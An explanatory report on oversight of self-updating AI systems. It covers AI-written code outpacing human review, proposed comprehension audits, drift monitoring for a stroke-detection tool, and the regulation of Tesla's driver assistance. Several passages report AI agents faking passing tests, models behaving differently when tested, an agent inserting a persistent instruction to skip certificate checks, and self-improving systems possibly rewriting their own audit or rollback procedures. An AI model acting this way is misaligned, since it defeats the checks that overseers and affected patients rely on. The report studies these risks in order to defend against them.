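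Effective challenge is still a better model for approving updates than a signature from the release manager. A company that makes the stroke tool could employ a validator who doesn't report to the product team, can block a release, and chooses which tests to run. A small company might hire an outside laboratory instead.

US regulators' 2026 revision of the guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). If a bank lets an AI agent rewrite its credit model, the guidance presumably still applies to the credit model but not to the agent.

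## What must people understand when AI writes the updates?

A reviewer who can't follow a file can ask the engineer who changed it. But if an AI agent made the change, the engineer who requested it may have only typed a short prompt and watched the tests pass. Then nobody at the company can answer the reviewer's questions, even if every line of the code is readable.

### How much AI already writes

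Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite similar figures from two competitors in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Greg Brockman said in an interview that AI writes 80% of OpenAI's code, and Sundar Pichai said it writes 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then approve. The companies reported these figures themselves and may not all have measured them in the same way.

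The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who decides what to build, so Anthropic also rates how much of each task AI does. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. The definition therefore requires human approval, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require understanding, because a person can approve a result without being able to explain it.

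People still seem to do the most important work. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

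Some of the people who direct the work, and could in principle explain it, no longer read much of the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement that Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage of adoption where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions.

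### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements of how AI-written code affects review come from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague can read and comment on before it is merged.

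Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The total number roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
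| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, while those that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. AI added changes much faster than the staff could read them.

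Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The thinner review was therefore probably due to the volume of code, which affected how all of it was reviewed.

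There was also no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that appear months later and code that has become harder to maintain. They also wouldn't detect a version of the stroke tool that missed more strokes, because the developer might never hear about the missed patients. The company was also a favourable case, because it had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

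### Two thousand public projects

Studies of public code give mixed evidence on how closely people review AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although the agents' requests were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people and AI wrote pull requests together, contributors closed most of them without an explicit review.

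Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. To identify AI's work, they looked for traces such as the line "Generated with Claude Code" or the account name of a coding agent. In the final quarter of that period, 17% of pull requests carried such a trace. The true share must be higher because many tools leave none.

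A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. In June 2026 the results were as follows.

| Pull requests | Reviewed, each pull request counted equally | Reviewed, repositories weighted by core contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI detected | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
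| From mass-submission accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

When every pull request counts equally, the human review rate was lower for AI's code than for other code, by a median of 8.1 points over the nine months. The gap disappears when each repository counts according to its number of core contributors. A likely reason is that a few projects merge many AI-written changes with little review. These projects lower the first average but barely affect the second if few people work on them. In a typical contributor's project, people therefore review AI's code about as often as other code. But a typical piece of AI's code is still less likely to get a review, which matters more to anyone who depends on the code.

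The 42 mass-submission accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. Their share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. Their review rate fell from about 50%, though only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the code.

The fall in comments is larger but harder to interpret. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per 1,000 lines, so the rate has more than halved, even for code with no trace of AI. Much of this is because the changes got longer. The published counts imply that a reviewed pull request without detected AI averaged about 370 lines and 1.45 comments in early 2024, and about 600 lines and 1.10 comments in June 2026. Reviewers may also write fewer comments because an AI tool has already pointed out the small mistakes, and a reviewer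 can fully understand a change without having anything to say about it.

Bodkin and colleagues cite more direct evidence about understanding from randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they were not significantly faster. The effect may be smaller for experts who already know the system an agent is changing.

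### Asking people to explain their work

Since counts of reviews and comments can't establish what anyone understands, Bodkin and colleagues propose to ask. In their *comprehension audit*, independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research can explain it. The audit examines the people, while most other audits examine the product or the company's procedures. It would work like this:

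1. *Selection.* The auditors need the skills of subject experts and enough time inside the company to learn its systems. They choose a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the way a model is trained, which may consist of hundreds of pull requests. They pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, for example a team that is merging more code with fewer comments.
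2. *Short notice.* The auditors study the code and records without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting, soon enough that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until it does.
3. *Unaided answers.* The contributors answer questions aloud, for about ninety minutes at most. They may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
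4. *Grading.* For each important question, at least one person must be able to answer. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, of what the code does and of how the work proceeded, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain the inside of a neural network better than the field in general can. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure.
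5. *Halt.* After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures can suspend a department's right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the halt continues in the meantime. The company may not punish individuals for a failed audit.

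Bodkin and colleagues describe an invented team whose program tries out many training settings and automatically promotes the best resulting model. The team lead explains the design well. When the auditor asks about runs that stop early, he replies that the program leaves them out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it gives those runs the median score of the completed runs wherever a score is missing. An unfinished run could therefore rank first using scores from tests that were never run, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every pull request and all the automatic tests had passed.

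In another invented case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. He can't justify leaving out the first, but he knows exactly what he did and which causes he considered, so the team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate ignorance from poor judgment, even though this means a pass is no evidence that the work is good. They want to measure understanding alone and to avoid giving people a reason to hide mistakes.

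Auditing a sample is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a share f of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. At 5%, the same 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise them.

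A small random audit will also miss most failures. If a laboratory produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter and its staff don't understand 250 of them, 17 random audits will catch about four of those and miss about 246. The audit can reveal a problem and give staff a reason to keep up with their agents, but it can't replace the review of each update. Auditors who follow warning signs may do better if the signs predict poor understanding, which nobody has tested.

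No laboratory has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory about 150, not counting initial training and access. That is a small amount of time for a company of this kind. But if the pilot found no gaps, either the staff could understand everything or the audit could be failing to detect gaps. Auditors could find out which by including a few contributions that a team has deliberately not studied, much as a company can test its reviewer with planted updates.

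Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That access would make it practical to audit what the staff understand, although neither promise includes such an audit.

### Approving a change to how updates are made

An AI agent can write the next version of a product, and it can also rewrite the procedure that produces new versions. Nguyen and colleagues separate these with a pair of equations, shown here in simplified form:

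- next version = E(current version, experience, θ)
- next θ = F(θ, experience)

E is the process of updating, θ is its settings, and F is a slower process that changes those settings. For the stroke tool, the experience is last quarter's scans. The settings include how the developer selects and labels scans, and which tests a version has to pass. A reviewer who approves version 1.9 accepts only that version and can run it on test scans first, whereas approving a new θ affects version 1.9 and every later version, none of which exists yet.

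Suppose an agent trying to raise the tool's score changes the test to leave out strokes on which the experts disagreed. If 10 strokes in every 100 are disputed and the tool catches only 3 of those, its measured sensitivity rises from 87% (87 of 100) to 93% (84 of 90) without helping any patient. A later version could then get several points worse and still score above the figure published for version 1.0.

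In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey research on systems that revise the mechanism that produces their updates and then reuse the revised mechanism. They divide each round of improvement into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and putting it into effect. A recursively improving system can also apply these steps to its update mechanism. They warn that changing the mechanism may invalidate earlier checks, and that a system able to modify its own audit or rollback procedures may undermine human oversight.

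In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), a harmful change outlasted its cause. The researchers used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves a second agent and also improves its own method for doing so. They added tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which a program would normally reject. In response, the improving agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean data. A reviewer who compared one of these versions only with its predecessor would have seen no new problem, because both contained the instruction.

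Pu and colleagues recommend judging a change in the process by *paired continuations*. The developer starts from one version, lets the old and new processes each continue from it with the same budget, and compares the versions they produce. The stroke tool's developer could use archived scans to replay the last eight quarters under both processes. The comparison is fair only if neither process can change the final test. Such comparisons need to cover safety as well as performance. Pu and colleagues found that studies of reused improvement mechanisms mostly measure gains in capability and less often check whether the system still obeys its constraints or whether people can still intervene.

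Some changes to the process don't need this much work. A faster program for loading scans, for example, is unlikely to affect which versions pass. A company could let its agents make changes like that, but require a person to approve anything that alters the choice of data, the tests, the archive of old versions or the release gate. The FDA's change plans already contain a similar rule for manufacturers that depart from the authorised protocol.

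### Understanding, tests or a written argument?

People disagree about what should justify approval when AI does most of the work. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a consensus statement against letting AI systems copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part. The statement doesn't mention understanding, which Bodkin and colleagues also require. They argue that approval of AI's output means nothing if the approver doesn't understand it.

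Their best argument is that tests only catch problems somebody thought to test for. A person who understands how the stroke tool measures vessels can foresee that retraining might affect the 60 mm threshold and ask for a test of it. If nobody understands the tool, nobody will notice that the test is missing.

But understanding takes time to acquire and doesn't guarantee that people will find the faults. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company that waits for its staff to catch up may fall behind one that doesn't. Well-informed reviewers also miss visible faults. Large organisations have long run software that no single employee fully understood, which is why Bodkin and colleagues require understanding only from the team as a whole.

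Others would let tests and AI reviewers replace people in reading code. Their best evidence comes from He and colleagues' company, where AI took over much of the reviewing and measured quality didn't fall. An AI reviewer can also read every change, while about half of that company's pull requests received only a human approval without comment, which may have involved little reading. Regulators already approve neural networks whose weights nobody can read, so it may seem inconsistent to insist that people read the code around them.

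The objection is that the tests and the AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Jarmak notes that a record of an agent's tests passing may not show that they exercised the relevant behaviour or that the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If each misses half of the faults that the other misses, 5% get past both, and the share may be higher still if a company uses the same model for both reviewers. Agents also sometimes fake a passing test, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

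Even extensive testing can miss some of a model's failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Someone had to look at what the model was doing and recognise it as a failure before OpenAI could build a test for it.

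In September 2026, OpenAI proposed basing approval on an assurance case, which a developer would need before continuing training. It had already taken steps in that direction in August, when it kept many workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements for its Astra models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it also held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

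This approach is attractive because it applies earlier than most approval, which comes just before release. A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, and a fault introduced during training may be hard to remove. An assurance case can also draw on test results, AI reviews and explanations from people who understand the system.

However, it is harder to argue that a system is safe before it exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases for deploying a system in a given context. Before a training run, the developer has only the previous model, some smaller experiments and a prediction of what more training will do. The case for continuing would therefore have to rely more on containment and monitoring, which the developer can test beforehand, than on how the future model will behave. Because the developer writes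 the case and wants to continue, someone independent should have the power to reject it.

These approaches are easier to reconcile than they look. Bodkin and colleagues would accept less human oversight if a strong assurance case supported it, though they know of no case that has been shown to do so. Meanwhile, a company could let tests and AI reviewers approve small changes that it can quickly undo, and require people to understand changes to the tests, the limits and the update process.

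An assurance case doesn't remove the need for understanding either, because AI can write the case as easily as the code. A reviewer could receive 300 fluent pages that nobody at the company has thought about. A comprehension audit would be a good defence. The auditor could pick a few claims from the case at random and ask the people who signed it to explain, without AI, why the evidence supports each claim and what would prove it wrong.

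## When should an approval end?

An approval that was right when a reviewer signed it can be wrong two years later, even if nobody has changed the software. Scanners, patients and working habits change, so even a locked stroke tool will receive different scans over time, a change called drift.

Unlike an update, drift leaves no evidence such as a new version number or checksum. A hospital could run a checksum every night and confirm that it has the approved version while the tool misses more and more strokes. A rule that reopens the review only when the product changes will therefore never catch drift.

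### A sepsis alarm in the spring of 2020

Many American hospitals use a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 hospitals before and during the first wave of COVID-19. Alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020 because too many were false alarms.

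The patients had changed. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many had COVID-19, a new disease that looks a lot like sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted alerts but didn't check how many were correct. Some of the extra alerts probably were, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But nobody could still rely on accuracy figures from before the pandemic.

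Robots have a further problem because their own bodies change. Nguyen and colleagues list wear, sensor drift and maintenance among the reasons a frozen model gets worse over years of use.

A system can also distort the data that people use to judge it. Suppose radiologists start with the scans flagged by a stroke detection tool and reach the others at the end of a long shift. They will find fewer of the strokes that the tool missed, so its recorded miss rate will fall. If the developer trains the next version on those records, that version will learn to classify scans with overlooked strokes as normal. A sepsis tool can instead appear less accurate than it is. A correct warning leads to early treatment, the patient never becomes seriously ill, and the record shows a false alarm.

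### Adding up small excesses

Suppose 25 hospitals confirm 50 strokes a week between them. At the usual miss rate of 13%, the tool misses 6.5 of these on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.13 × 0.87), or about 2.4. New scanners then raise the miss rate to 18%, which is 9 a week. A single week with 9 misses proves nothing, because chance often produces one. The *cumulative sum*, a method from factory quality control, adds up the weekly excesses:

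S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the week's miss rate minus 13%, measured in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a good year can't hide a later decline. An alarm sounds when S exceeds the limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, nine weeks might look like this.

| Week | Missed, of 50 | z | S |
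|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 2.3 | 5.3 (alarm) |

A rule that triggers only when one week's misses reach three standard deviations above normal would have required 14 misses in a week, so it would never have triggered.

Standard tables for this method give an average of 10.4 weeks to an alarm after a rise of one standard deviation. A rise in the miss rate from 13% to 18% is 1.05 standard deviations, so the alarm would take about ten weeks on average. In that time the tool misses about 25 more strokes than it would have at the old rate. If the miss rate stays at 13%, the tables give one false alarm in about 930 weeks, or 18 years. The real interval would be somewhat shorter, because the tables are based on a symmetrical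 bell curve and counts of misses are skewed. Lowering h to 4 shortens the average wait for a real alarm to about eight weeks, but false alarms then occur about every six years.

A hospital that sees only two strokes a week can't do this alone, since it would need almost five years to collect the 500 strokes the alarm needs. Somebody has to pool data across hospitals, which makes a problem at one of them harder to detect. If the tool starts missing 38% of strokes at one of the 25 hospitals, the overall miss rate rises only to 14%, and the alarm takes about three years on average to go off. The separate alert counts for each make of scanner would probably reveal the problem much sooner.

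### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

The calculation assumed that the hospitals know each week which patients had strokes. If confirming a diagnosis takes three weeks, the alarm comes three weeks later, after another seven or eight avoidable misses.

Diagnoses that never arrive do more damage, because the strokes that nobody confirms are mostly the ones the tool missed. An alert leads to further tests, but a patient whose scan set off no alert may go home and turn up at a different hospital a week later. Suppose the tool misses 9 of 50 strokes, a true miss rate of 18%, and the hospitals never learn of 40% of those misses. They would record an average of 5.4 misses among 46.4 known strokes, or 11.6%, and the tool would seem to have improved on the approved 13%.

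The comparison is fairer if the hospitals measured the original rate in the same incomplete way. A true 13% would then have appeared as 8.2%, and the rise to 11.6% would set off the alarm after about 14 weeks. But this comparison works only while the share of unrecorded misses stays the same.

Experts could reread a random sample of the scans that set off no alert. But if one scan in ten shows a blockage, they would find only one or two missed strokes in 100 rereadings.

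### What should reopen a review?

An alarm is one of several events that should send an approved system back to a reviewer.

| Event | Example for the stroke tool | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The cumulative sum passes 5 | Recent scans from each make of scanner, after ruling out a counting error |
| Changed operating parameter | The threshold moves from 60 to 55 mm | The whole tool at the new setting |
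| New use | A hospital without a radiologist at night installs it | The assumption that someone promptly reads every scan |
| Incident | A patient is harmed after the tool sends no alert | Whether other patients are exposed to the same fault |
| Accumulated small updates | Eight updates have passed since the last full review | The current version against version 1.0 and the best version since, to catch bio-creep |
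| Expiry date | The approval is five years old | Everything, including whether the tests still measure what matters |

Only an expiry date ends an approval even if nobody is paying attention. It also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. A US aircraft type certificate normally stays in force until its holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, so the regulator needs a reason to end it. Under the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, certificates issued by certification bodies last at most five years for AI in products such as medical devices, and at most four for other high-risk systems. To renew one, the developer has to show that the system still deserves it. Renewals take up reviewers' time even when nothing is wrong with the system, so the length of an approval should depend on how fast the conditions of use are changing.

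A system can stay in use when its review is reopened. A change to a threshold can be held back until a reviewer has checked it, but an incident may require restricting the system the same day.

### Going back to an earlier version

The reviewer who reopens a file first needs to know what was running, where and when. The model's version number alone isn't enough. In the earlier threshold example, the retrained model needed an alert threshold of 55 instead of 50. If a technician later restores the old model but leaves the threshold at 55, the hospital will be running a combination that nobody approved and that will miss more strokes than either approved version.

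The record should therefore link the model, the ordinary code, the settings, the training data and the approved conditions of use. Zheng and colleagues would also keep versions of the specification for each learned component's assumptions about its inputs, and revise it as evidence from use comes in.

A staged release, in which a few hospitals get the new version first, catches large faults. If two hospitals use the update for four weeks, they will see about 16 strokes. An update that misses half of them will stand out, since the old version would have missed about two. An update that misses 18% of strokes instead of 13% would add less than one miss, so it would almost certainly pass the trial.

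Rollback means restoring the earlier version when an update turns out badly. It is quick if the developer has kept that version in working order, but the hospital will have changed in the meantime. It may have replaced the scanners whose images the old version read best, or arranged the specialists' rota around the new version's alerts. If radiologists have stopped reading scans that don't trigger an alert, restoring the old software won't make them start again. Restoring a robot's earlier controller doesn't undo the wear on its joints. And if the faulty version helped to label scans, its mistakes stay in the training data after the rollback.

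Nguyen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly store what a robot learns after deployment in small, removable modules and leave the main weights unchanged. This makes changes to the model easier to undo, but not changes to the staff or the scanners.

### A car approved in April and changed in November

Vehicle regulators have had to write rules for products that change after sale. UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its update management system and to renew it at least every three years. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects any approved function, and keep a record. An identification number links the approved function to particular software. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or to a safe state, but this requirement doesn't protect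 drivers from an update that installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive badly.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. Manufacturers must report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). For systems that drive without supervision, the UN rules that governments had drafted by early 2026 would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in use.

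The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, applied these ideas to a system that changes often. In April 2026 it approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after more than 18 months of tests. Despite the system's name, the RDW classes it as driver assistance, and the driver remains responsible. CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* reports that Tesla must check any update to the system with the RDW beforehand. In the US, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks afterwards.

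The RDW approved version 2026.3.6. A day before the announcement, according to The Next Web (2026), Elon Musk described a coming version 15, whose model would have ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Version 15 might have the same name and purpose, but the RDW would have learned little about the new model from its test drives.

Once cars were on the road, the RDW raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that by June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it doesn't define "relevant". Even if there were no serious crashes at all, the 3/n rule gives only an upper bound on their rate of one per 8 million kilometres. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million kilometres of driving, so this record is far too short to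 show whether the system makes fatal crashes more or less likely.

The same month, Reuters reported that Tesla had given the RDW safety figures that independent researchers called misleading. The infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). The RDW replied that it had compared test cars in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked the system, had its own experts check Tesla's statistics, and done more than 1,000 test runs itself. If so, the approval may not depend on the disputed figures. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what the RDW can publish. Serious doubt about the original evidence ought to be enough to reopen a review, even if nothing has gone wrong on the road. In this case, an independent expert with access to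 the file could have resolved that doubt.

In November the RDW approved a change to an operating parameter. Drivers could now let the system exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe* gives the example of a road with a limit of 100 km/h, where the old setting allowed 150. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 150 needs almost twice the distance of a car at 110, the new maximum on that road. The RDW called the change minor and left the approval in force on the same conditions.

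This is a reasonable way to treat a tighter limit, but a poor way to treat a request to return to 50%, even though the number is the same. Even a tighter limit can have side effects. Tesla explains in *Article 39*, a page on the exemptions it requested, that the system sometimes exceeds the limit to match the surrounding traffic. The RDW tested the new behaviour and found no adverse effects.

The pressure for the change seems to have come from other governments, whose votes Tesla needed for approval across the EU. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that two EU countries objected to the speed margin in May, and that Germany agreed the 10% cap with Tesla in October before backing EU-wide approval. A further update made the car warn inattentive drivers earlier and, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, required hands on the wheel above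 130 km/h.

### Weapons that learn

The 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires a system to be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

Unlike the EU's definition of a substantial modification, the rule makes no exception for changes planned in advance. It also applies when the system changes itself. Taken literally, it rules out continuous learning in the field, so a developer would have to collect what the system had learned and release it in batches.

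A change in the system is still what triggers a review of its approval. A model that recognises vehicles in a desert has the same operating state when an army moves it to a snowy forest, so the move alone would not trigger a review. Only a limit on where the army may use the model, or monitoring of its results, would do so.

### Auditing all the time

The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS proposes replacing occasional audits with continuous auditing. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* observes that traditional audits take place every six to twelve months, which leaves long gaps.

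The method has two phases. In the first, the developer identifies the system's risks, turns them into measurable quality requirements, and sets up software to collect evidence. In the second, automatic checks run throughout the model's life on its datasets, parameters, test results and robustness measures. The evidence goes through a standard interface to outside auditors, who assess it independently and report to an authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

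For the stroke tool, this could quickly expose a retrained model that nobody had declared, or a dataset without any scans from one make of scanner. It would not detect a rise in missed strokes any sooner, because even if a computer recalculated the miss rate every hour, it would still take about ten weeks to collect enough confirmed strokes.

Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent charts and each gives a false alarm once in 930 weeks, the auditor will get a false alarm about once a year on average. Revoking the approval automatically each time would be intolerable, so it makes sense that Fraunhofer FOKUS leaves the decision to an authority.

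### Who can switch it off?

The body that granted an approval may be slow to withdraw it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

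Others can often act sooner. A hospital can turn off an alert in minutes, as Michigan's did, and a developer can disable a version remotely within hours. A suspension can also apply to a single driver. The RDW explains that Tesla's system temporarily can't be switched on by a driver who keeps looking away from the road. It would be sensible to let any of these parties suspend a system on suspicion, and to require an independent reviewer's agreement before it is used again.

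An approval can also end slowly. The Dutch approval of Tesla's system is provisional, and an EU committee was due to discuss it, and possibly vote, on 15 December 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* cites the Danish road authority as saying that if the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and other countries will have to withdraw the approvals they based on it. Six months gives owners time to adjust, but it would be far too long if the EU rejected the system because of a dangerous fault. A regulator would then need to use its separate powers to impose measures at once.

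Suspending a system also does harm if people have come to depend on it. Suppose a hospital has no radiologist at night, 100 stroke patients arrive at night in a year, and the tool's sensitivity has fallen from 87% to 82%. Switching the tool off would leave the 82 patients it would have caught waiting until morning, and would not help the other 18. The hospital would do better to keep the tool on and arrange for a radiologist elsewhere to read the night's scans. Suspending the tool does little harm where radiologists already read every scan within minutes.

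Before signing, a reviewer can make approval conditional on the hospital practising how to work without the tool. The hospital could turn the tool off for one announced day every quarter and measure how long patients wait. If the waits become dangerous, the hospital has come to depend on the tool more than the approval assumed, which is a reason to reopen the review.
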